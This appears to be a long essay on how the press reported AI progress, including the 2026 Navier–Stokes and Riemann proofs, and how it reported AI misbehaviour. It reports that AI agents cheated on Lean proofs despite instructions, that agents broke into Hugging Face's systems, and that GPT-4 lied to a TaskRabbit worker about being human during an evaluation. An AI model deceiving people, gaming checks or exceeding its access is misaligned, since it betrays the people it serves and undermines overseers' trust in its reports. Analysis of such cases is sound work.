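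Marcus could also point out that Lean, which checked the AI proofs of 2026, is a symbolic system. But OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof before writing it in Lean, so the neural network contributed much more to the proof than the essay would have led readers to expect.

### The November 2024 reports about scaling

On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with the headline "OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI". Three men with a stake in the question also commented publicly. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language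 model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Marcus published a post whose title began "CONFIRMED", and Sam Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall".

The November 2024 reports of slowing gains from pre-training were largely right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users thought the improvement modest. But Reuters had also described another way to improve models, letting them use more computing power while working through a problem, and OpenAI had demonstrated this with o1 in September 2024. Anyone who concluded in November that AI progress had stalled was therefore understating it, given the evidence already public. OpenAI announced o3 about six weeks after the first report.

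The mistake was easy to make because "scaling" can mean either pre-training on more text or using more computing power of any kind, and the reports were evidence only about pre-training.

### Forecasts about FrontierMath

Epoch AI published its FrontierMath problems in the same month, and the best models solved less than 2% of them. Epoch AI had shown some of the problems to leading mathematicians. Terence Tao predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years at least", and Timothy Gowers thought that getting even one right was well beyond the systems of the day. Neither was known for dismissing AI or had anything obvious to gain from doing so.

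Six weeks later, OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for the unreleased version of o3. In December 2025 it reported about 40% for GPT-5.2 on the main set of problems. After the o3 announcement, Epoch AI explained that the problems fell into three tiers, the easiest at the level of a strong undergraduate, and that Tao and Gowers had been commenting on exceptionally hard ones. News stories often applied their remarks to the whole test.

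Tao's forecast was too cautious even for FrontierMath's hard tier. By September 2026, less than two years later, an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which no mathematician had managed. Every FrontierMath question, by contrast, has an answer that its author already knew. But the forecast was not an underclaim when Tao made it, because a score below 2% gave little reason to expect faster progress.

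### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models with a reasoning mode on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. They reported a "complete accuracy collapse" once the puzzles passed a certain size.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. Models began to fail at around eight discs, which take 255 moves. Giving them the algorithm, so they only had to follow its steps, did not help.

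Most coverage went further. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) reported that the limitations suggested the systems "aren't truly reasoning at all". Cybernetic Forests' *Complete Accuracy Collapse* (2025), a commentator's newsletter, used the word "proves". The subheading of The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) called the paper "pretty devastating", quoting Marcus. Marcus's fuller view was milder, since he also said the findings did not mean progress in deep learning was dead, because language models are only one form of it, according to Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*.

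The strong version came from the paper itself. Shojaee and colleagues called the models' thinking an illusion in their title and wrote of possible "fundamental barriers", though they acknowledged in their limitations section that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Apple competes with the companies whose models it tested, and Live Science's *AI reasoning models aren't as smart* described the study as a major blow to those competitors. Apple therefore had an interest in the result, but nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers slanted the tests.

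Within three days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* with three main objections. The first was that a complete answer could be too long for the models to write. Models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and Lawsen counted about ten per move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few for a complete list of moves for 13 discs. The table compares this explanation with another, that models make occasional slips, and assumes for illustration that a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time.

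| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the full list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 (over the limit) | almost zero |

The length limit cannot explain failures at eight or nine discs. Lawsen admitted this and argued that the models chose to stop early, citing an output posted on X in which a model wrote that it would not continue the list "to avoid making this too long". This probably explains some failures. But the last column shows that a small, constant error rate also produces what looks like a collapse, even if the model's reasoning doesn't change at eight discs.

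The second objection was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked the models wrong for not finding one. This error doesn't fully explain the models' failures, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

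Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded. This was good evidence that the models knew the procedure, although they could have recalled the program, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. Lawsen acknowledged having run too few trials for firm statistics.

The rebuttal also had calibration problems. Lawsen corrected a mistake in the first version and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. By the time Lawsen explained that the paper had begun as a joke, people were already sharing it as a refutation.

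The paper showed that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand, which matters to anyone who wants to leave an AI system running unsupervised. The claim that they were "not truly reasoning at all" was much broader and a poor guide to later results. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

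### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after a long build-up in which Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Some charts in the launch presentation had bars of the wrong height, and the software that chooses which version of the model answers a question failed for part of the first day. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Five days after the release, The New Yorker published "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

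Two days after the release, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading companies' models performed about equally well, and that no company was pulling ahead with a self-improving system. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote around the same time that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively proven wrong.

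GPT-5's launch supported Sacks's point about competition, but it could not show that AI was becoming less worrying, because several companies can be level with one another while all their models improve quickly.

Better evidence on the pace of progress was available the day GPT-5 launched. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its estimate for o3, released less than four months earlier, was about an hour and a half. METR had found that this task length was doubling roughly every seven months, which would predict a rise of about 45% between the two releases. The measured rise was about 50%. The margin of error for GPT-5 was wide, from about one hour to more than four, but the estimates showed no sign of a slowdown.

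Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from comparing it with o3, which many of the heaviest users had already been using. They saw four months of progress under a name that led them to expect a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 was not a test of scaling.

Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An official who had stopped preparing for dangerous AI because of the launch would have lost most of the time available.

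### Gebru and Bender on the summer of 2026

On 22 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, MIT Technology Review published "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype" by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, the linguist who had dismissed the Q* story. The magazine's Japanese edition carried it two days later as *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Gebru and Bender, 2026). Gebru and Bender review the summer's news, including Anthropic's statement that its Claude Mythos model found software vulnerabilities better than most security experts, the Hugging Face break-in and the mathematical results. They ask whether the public was watching technical breakthroughs or marketing, and they criticise journalists for repeating the companies' humanlike language.

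Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish translation, opens with an argument about responsibility. It argues that calling software a "superintelligence" or a "rogue model" treats the product as the one that acted, which advertises it as superhuman and helps the company avoid responsibility. The argument is sound however capable the systems are, and it is stronger if they are powerful, because a company owes more care when it runs a dangerous system than when it runs a harmless one.

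According to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, the essay also reports that security experts saw the break-in more as negligence by OpenAI than as models acting by themselves. Both can be true, since a company can neglect basic security and its agents can find and use the gap without being told to. Eight days earlier in The Nation, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) had drawn the opposite lesson from the summer's news, urging readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Regulators could hold the companies to account whichever view of the technology is right.

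The argument about credit is also partly separate from the question of ability. InternetUA reports that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of plagiarism and of breaching research ethics, and that Tristan Buckmaster had suggested that the company had borrowed work improperly. Using other people's ideas without credit would be wrong even if the proof were flawless. The accusation has some bearing on ability, because a system that starts with a strong hint has less left to do, but OpenAI's agents still had to produce a proof that Lean accepted.

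Gebru and Bender were too dismissive of the mathematics. By InternetUA's account, they wrote that mathematicians who were first impressed by OpenAI's announcement later found the results less new than they had seemed, and they denied that the model had made a deep intellectual breakthrough. Doubts about the novelty of the method were reasonable, since the approach came largely from Diego Córdoba and a colleague. But the theorem was new, and the proof and its Lean file had been public for two weeks. Presenting the episode mainly as marketing therefore understated the achievement, given the evidence available that day.

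The October results are evidence against the explanation that OpenAI's model had merely finished someone else's nearly complete work. A borrowed idea might account for one theorem, but hardly for several hundred results, some of which Leech and colleagues put at Fields Medal level. The low success rate and the withdrawn proofs are reasons for caution about any single result in that release, but not about the release as a whole. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Gebru and Bender could not have known any of this when they wrote their essay in September, but anyone who repeats its view of the mathematics now has much less excuse. On 5 November, Duran (2026) still introduced an interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the talk of superintelligence was "a massive marketing scheme".

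InternetUA also reports Gebru and Bender's argument that AI improves fastest in fields like programming and mathematics, which suit the training of models because software can check the answers. This is a good reason not to assume that a system which proves theorems will be equally good at diplomacy or medicine. But hacking is also easy to check, since an attack either succeeds or fails, so by the same reasoning one of the abilities that matters most for safety should improve quickly.

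Bender (2026) gives another reason to doubt that skills carry over. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" lumps together unrelated technologies, such as protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots, and so makes it seem that one technology can do everything. This is a good objection to using a chess program as evidence about chatbots, but it applies less well to large language models, because a single one can write programs, search the literature and prove theorems.

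In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes the political argument that hype is a problem because it concentrates power in the AI industry, not because it misdescribes AI. This argument would hold even if AI systems proved many new theorems. But Green also recommends undermining the legitimacy of people who spread hype. If commentators did so whether or not a particular claim was true, people would find it harder to recognise an accurate warning from the same companies.

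### Who corrects an underclaim

These cases give almost no evidence that speakers correct overclaims more often than underclaims. Weil withdrew one of the four overclaims in the previous section by deleting the post, and none of the speakers in the six cases here seems to have withdrawn anything. But if one withdrawal fell at random among the ten cases, it would land among the four overclaims 40% of the time.

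The comparison also depends on what counts as a correction. If any public rebuttal counted, the underclaims would appear to have been corrected quickly. Altman answered the scaling reports within days and Lawsen answered the Apple paper in three days, whereas the chemists' critique of GNoME took more than four months to appear.

No published study seems to have counted corrections of both overclaims and underclaims. Researchers would have to sample claims without knowing how they turned out, record when evidence showed any of them to be wrong, and check whether the outlet told its readers within, say, a month. If outlets corrected 30% of overclaims and 15% of underclaims, the study would need about 120 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

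There are reasons to expect underclaims to be corrected less often than overclaims. One expert can refute a specific claim like "ten previously unsolved problems" in an afternoon, but "hitting a wall" is harder to refute because it includes no date or number. An underclaim usually becomes wrong when a company releases something better, and reporters cover the release as a new story without revisiting the earlier claim. The people with the strongest motive to correct underclaims work for AI companies, and readers have good reason to discount what they say.

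Newsrooms have organised mainly against overclaims. The Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction* describes one of its finalists, a package of MIT Technology Review articles meant to reset expectations about AI. A series on abilities that the press had understated would be just as easy to commission, and could start with the magazine's own essay of 22 September.

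## How the 2026 Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were reported

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's AI model, Claude. Each announcement came with a file that outsiders could run to check the claim, which reporters almost never get with AI news.

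The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid can become infinite under the equations for moving fluids. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from an uninteresting family of exceptions. If so, the number of primes up to any given size is always close to the number mathematicians expect.

### What outsiders can check in a Lean file

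Anyone who runs a published Lean file can confirm the theorem stated in it without trusting the company or following the argument. People still have to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* told readers in September.

On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask of AI-written Lean proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile without errors? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small program at Lean's core that accepts or rejects each step? The last two matter because AI agents sometimes cheat. In a DeepMind test mentioned in The Next Web's *The mathematicians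 published machine-checkable proofs*, 100 agents worked on 71 problems written in Lean, and 14% cheated after DeepMind had told them not to.

"Checked in Lean" can therefore mean that the company ran the check or that outsiders did. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the last two tests on many of OpenAI's October results. A Lean check also may not cover the proof in the accompanying paper. Torres lists a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem holds either way, but Lean did not check the argument that readers of the paper rely on to learn why it is true.

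### Navier–Stokes, day by day

By 22 August Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. They held it back because the explanation their AI models had written was barely readable. Outsiders therefore couldn't examine the result behind the rumour that prompted OpenAI to start work on 1 September. On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumour was probably about him, and on Sunday 6 September he spoke by phone with two of the company's staff, including Sébastien Bubeck. He posted the proofs and a statement about those conversations at 11:58 p.m. New York time on Monday.

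Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* relied on Buckmaster's statement because OpenAI had not yet replied to the magazine. "May have" in the headline and "reportedly" in the text were right, since the only evidence was Buckmaster's account of phone calls about a proof he hadn't seen. But further down, the story stated flatly that the problem "as written, is solved". It also attributed to Buckmaster the claim that OpenAI had solved it with a single prompt. His statement described nearly the opposite. OpenAI staff had told him that they simply gave the model the problem, but he then learned during the call that a team had worked on it, tried several approaches and set the model easier problems first.

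OpenAI announced its result about twelve hours after Buckmaster's post. After the press call, but before OpenAI's files were out, The Next Web counted "two claims and one set of published files", which was Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Quanta's headline had no hedge, but its second paragraph began "If the result holds up to further scrutiny". In Scientific American's second report, Howlett explained that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" correctness, which told readers more than the word "claims" alone would have.

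On 9 September, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the long-running theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, handled the uncertainty unusually well. It called the solution "an incredible accomplishment" but admitted to still trying to understand what had happened between the two teams. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published a day later, was less consistent. It called the announcement of "the solution" a milestone, then wrote that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

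Reporters were less careful about what the theorem means. Scientific American's two stories called the equations "fundamentally flawed" and "fatally flawed". Quanta explained that the result has no immediate practical consequences because the equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth, while real fluids are made of molecules. Scientific American gave more attention than Quanta to the proof's dependence on an outside force acting on the fluid. The official problem includes this force, but most experts leave it out, so some mathematicians might say that OpenAI had solved the problem through a loophole. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result without that force. According to Torres, Terence Tao described their proof as readable but incomplete.

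### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to the forcing method after hearing about his work with Alpöge. He also said that Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge worked for a competitor. When Buckmaster said he would go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" He had used OpenAI's Codex for his drafts, and he asked whether the model had seen them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained it on such data. He added in his statement that he was not accusing anyone of anything and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

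OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its publication. Bubeck said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. He acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but added, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

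The two accounts conflict less than the coverage suggested. According to the subheading of Howlett's story, OpenAI "has denied all allegations", but Quanta reported that the company had admitted that rumours about the pair inspired its work. OpenAI also gave them priority on the Euler result. Chen's and Bubeck's denials are about searching user data and prompting the model. They don't settle the question about training that Buckmaster said nobody had answered, or whether a rumour alone could have been a useful hint. Knowing that somebody has just succeeded on a hard problem makes it easier to decide where to spend several million dollars of computing.

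Reporters mostly separated allegation from fact here. The Next Web told readers not to treat Buckmaster's account of the private calls as established, and added that outsiders couldn't verify OpenAI's assurances either. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week*, which reposted OpenAI's announcement from X, noted that the post named neither Buckmaster and Alpöge nor Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the approach. OpenAI's paper does cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

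### Riemann, from "claims" to "proves"

On 12 August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* corrected an exaggeration. Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but, as the subheading noted, could not prove the hypothesis itself, which was accurate in August. On 6 October, OpenAI's mass release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker statement that the zeta function's zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they might lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) came out 13 days later, after number theorists had worked through the argument, so it could report that the result was right and explain why. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told the magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker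 one.

Alpöge finished his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 16 November and posted it on 20 November. A Chinese business report, *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (虎嗅网, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing horrible and denied a commercial motive. The shares fell about 12% on the day he posted the proof, according to *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis* (Lee, 2026). Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because the written version that Claude produced ran to more than 250,000 pages.

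That afternoon's headlines were cautious. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) used "claims" and "should Alpöge's proof be confirmed", and Scientific American used "claims to prove". The caution was sensible because, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong. Suppose only one in a thousand is right, and a simple Lean check passes 95% of correct proofs and one in a thousand faulty ones. A claim that passes then has only about a 49% chance of being right. If further checks cut the faulty passes to one in 100,000, the figure rises to 99%. Alpöge is a respected number theorist and deserved better starting odds, but the remaining checks were still worth waiting a day for.

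Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a second Scientific American report in which Sutherland put the chance of an error at "approximately zero". The magazine called the proof "almost certainly valid" but explained that researchers were still checking whether the code stated the original hypothesis and whether it exploited a loophole in Lean. These were the checks remaining on Buzzard's list.

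The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed at 13:55 UTC on Saturday, signed by the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib. They declared "full confidence" and went through Buzzard's questions:

- The statement was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it a year earlier, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
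- Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported file. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German explainer, gives Sutherland's count of 175,187 modules.
- Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.
- Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

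虎嗅网 reported that Claude had written one of those checkers. That checker alone would be weak evidence, since Claude had also helped to write the proof, but the official kernel and the third-party checkers did not depend on it. 虎嗅网 also pointed out that the file's four other main theorems cover only one family of related functions, Dirichlet L-functions, so "generalised Riemann hypothesis" is accurate only in that limited sense.

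Scientific American changed its headline from "claims to prove" to "proves" that Saturday, according to Torres. The second report seems to have dropped its "almost certainly" as well, judging by ponder's entry on a link-sharing site, *The AI Riemann hypothesis proof is true, independent mathematicians confirm*. Slashdot published *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) on Sunday.

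Other outlets were slower to drop their hedges. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), published on Monday 23 November, kept "may" in its headline although its first paragraph reported that Lean's maintainers had verified the proof. Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), published on 4 December, had "proof" in the headline but "claim to have solved" in the line beneath it. Neither outlet published a correction, though both pieces understated the evidence as clearly as "proves" would have overstated it on Friday afternoon.

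| When | Wording | What outsiders had | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September, before OpenAI announced | Scientific American: "may have just solved" | Buckmaster's account | Right |
| 8 September, after OpenAI announced | Quanta: "Has Solved" | OpenAI's announcement and its own Lean check | Slightly early, though the text hedged |
| 10 September | European Mathematical Society: "may finally have been resolved" | The Lean file, public for two days | Cautious |
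| 20 November | Dupré: "Claims" | A newly posted Lean file | Right |
| 20–21 November | Scientific American's second report: "almost certainly" | Outsiders' compilations, with two checks to go | Right |
| 21 November | Scientific American: "proves" | The joint certification | Right |
| 23 November | TechSpot: "may have fallen" | The joint certification | Late |
| 4 December | Forshaw: "claim to have solved" | The joint certification | Late |

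A reporter could also easily mistake a delay in awarding the million-dollar prize for doubt about the proof, and so keep hedging for too long. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided what to do, as Forshaw reports.

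### The human draft on the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) presented it as a "proposed proof" of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, separate from Claude's and "all human, with no AI". Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Vakil had meant to wait a year, and wrote that the draft was "so far looking good" and that he really hoped it worked.

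About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists a key calculation that may be wrong, an inference that does not hold, and a final part containing only placeholder text. Masullo had said he knew the draft contained many errors and that it was not fit to circulate.

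Some headlines gave the draft more credit than Vakil had. Quanta's was "As mathematicians race to verify AI Riemann proof, a human proof emerges". Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) ("There is another mathematician who may have proved the Riemann hypothesis") appeared roughly ten hours after Vakil's note about the problems. Two days later TechSpot used the same "may" for a proof that several independent programs had accepted. Readers could not have told from these two headlines that the proof TechSpot covered was close to certain and that the one Il Post covered had failed, at least for the time being.

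### What stayed in dispute

Anyone could soon see that both proofs were correct, and nobody seriously suggested that anyone had solved either problem before. The Lean files could not show how much the AI systems had done by themselves.

Reports on the Navier–Stokes proof gave incompatible accounts of how mathematicians and AI contributed. Quanta wrote that OpenAI's mathematicians had 10,000 "autonomous" agents "under their direction" and that the agents exchanged almost five million messages. The European Mathematical Society read OpenAI's paper as acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models had worked together. OpenAI reported that about 100 agents spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations before the larger effort began, which fits Buckmaster's description of a staged project better than it fits a single prompt.

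In covering the Riemann proof, Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from one prompt each. Alpöge wrote that he had found the right setting for the argument and that Claude had then far outpaced him. Headlines varied in whom they credited. Scientific American wrote that a "mathematician proves" the hypothesis, Euronews wrote that AI "just cracked" it, and Mowshowitz (2026) credited both in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. None of these headlines hedged about who did what, although reporters had much weaker evidence about that than about the theorem.

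Understanding the proof will take longer. In July Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate it from the idea. By that standard nobody understood Claude's proof in November, including Alpöge, who wrote that he had yet to master much of the mathematics around it. Buzzard also said in the July interview that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Four months later that was out of date, and Buzzard's own checklist helped to show it.

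Some mathematicians treated the lack of understanding as a defect in the proof. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could take responsibility for such a document and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The association posted the statement three hours before the Lean and Mathlib certification. Nobody can be fully certain of a long proof by a person either, as Masullo's draft showed the same week. The certification does not affect the objection about responsibility, which does not depend on whether the proof is correct.

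De Toffoli and Duede make the more careful case in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a person can in principle go through one and see for themselves why the theorem is true. A formal proof can be valid without giving anybody that insight. This is a good argument about what mathematics is for, and it would also apply to 17 million correct lines written by a human. But the quotation marks around "proof" in the title suggest to most readers that something is wrong with the result. "Proof" is another word with both a technical and an ordinary meaning, and this time the ambiguity helps the sceptics. People may also gain the missing insight later. Experts worked through the quasi-Riemann proof in under two weeks, and although Claude's new proof is vastly longer, Alpöge expects shorter versions.

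The most important question for safety is what else a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, called the hypothesis the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance, and argued that the same methods should work for anything one can test, including AI research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought that might be right but said such skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Outsiders can't test this directly, because Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic has not released.

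### Why most AI news has no such check

Lean works only on claims that can be stated as exact theorems. "This agent can run a research project for a week without help" can't be stated that way, because its truth depends on the project, the tools, how much help people gave and what counts as finishing, and honest testers could make different choices about each.

A single correct proof settles a theorem, however many attempts failed first, but claims about an AI's ability to hack or deceive also depend on how often it fails. An agent that breaks into one network in a thousand tries is much less dangerous than one that succeeds every second time, and a single successful break-in doesn't show which kind of agent it is. The company that developed the agent holds both the record of failed attempts and the model needed to run more tests.

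Finally, a proof contains all its own evidence, so a company can release it without revealing how its model works. Evidence about how an AI system behaved is in logs, prompts and training data, which companies treat as secret and which may contain customers' private work. Anyone can run OpenAI's Lean file for the Navier–Stokes proof, but to settle the dispute over whether Buckmaster's drafts had reached the model, OpenAI would have to let outsiders examine its training data and records, and a person would then have to judge what they found.

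## How tests and incidents of AI misbehaviour were reported

News reports that an AI system lied to someone or attacked a network often leave out the setting. The event may have happened in ordinary use or in a simulation with invented people, or someone may only have imagined it. If it happened in a test, readers also need to know what the testers told the system, which choices they left open to it, how many times they ran the test and whether a person helped. Several well-known stories were misleading because they omitted one of these facts.

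### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed approval from a human operator, who sometimes refused. The society's online summary quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation" and that the system killed the operator for getting in its way.

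News outlets picked up the summary on Thursday 1 June. Vice logged the changes it made to its story overnight. At 8:37 p.m. it put quotation marks around "kills" and added that no actual person had died. At 12:55 a.m. it changed the headline because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. By 7:30 a.m. the society had told Vice that Hamilton "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

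Unlike a simulation, which can surprise the people who build it, a thought experiment contains only what its author put in, so after the correction the story was not evidence of what any drone had done. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was still plausible, which is reasonable because AI systems that learn from points often find unintended ways to earn them.

An Air Force spokesperson said Colonel Hamilton's remarks had been taken out of context. But the society had quoted him describing a simulation in the past tense, so the reporters repeated fairly accurately what a well-placed official seemed to have said. Their mistake was to publish before the Air Force had answered.

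The correction reached only part of the coverage. PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the page's web address still describes the drone "going rogue and killing its simulated human operator". The article's subheading, "The robots aren't turning against us just yet", went further than the correction, which was only about one experiment. The South China Morning Post's headline, *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*, was accurate, but the article began "Killer AI is on the minds of US Air Force leaders." The fact-checkers Full Fact and PolitiFact published rebuttals of the claim.

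### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a document describing a company's tests of a model. A few lines of the card reported that GPT-4 had messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. It asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

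The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had run the test. In *The TaskRabbit example*, the Center later reproduced most of the exchange and acknowledged that the episode had attracted more attention than expected.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose to hire someone on TaskRabbit to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service | The testers, whose prompt also supplied a login, a false name and a payment card |
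| Write the job advertisement and pick a worker | GPT-4 |
| Type, click and take screenshots | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Go back to the same worker for help with a CAPTCHA | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's own plan with a two-sentence hint |
| Deny being a robot and invent the vision impairment | GPT-4 |
| Get through the last CAPTCHA | Nobody, because it expired before GPT-4 could enter the answer |

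The system card's account ended with the worker providing the answer, so its readers would naturally assume that the plan had worked.

Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* admitted that some details were unclear and reported the Alignment Research Center's finding that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources. But its headline had the order wrong, because GPT-4 had already hired the worker, who had finished the first job before asking whether GPT-4 was a robot.

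Vice's headline credited GPT-4 with too much of the plan, while Futurism made the opposite mistake and blamed the testers for a lie that the model had thought of. Futurism reported that the testers had prompted the model that it "should not reveal that I am a robot", but those were GPT-4's own words. Futurism probably misread the system card, which introduced the words by explaining that the testers had prompted the model to reason out loud.

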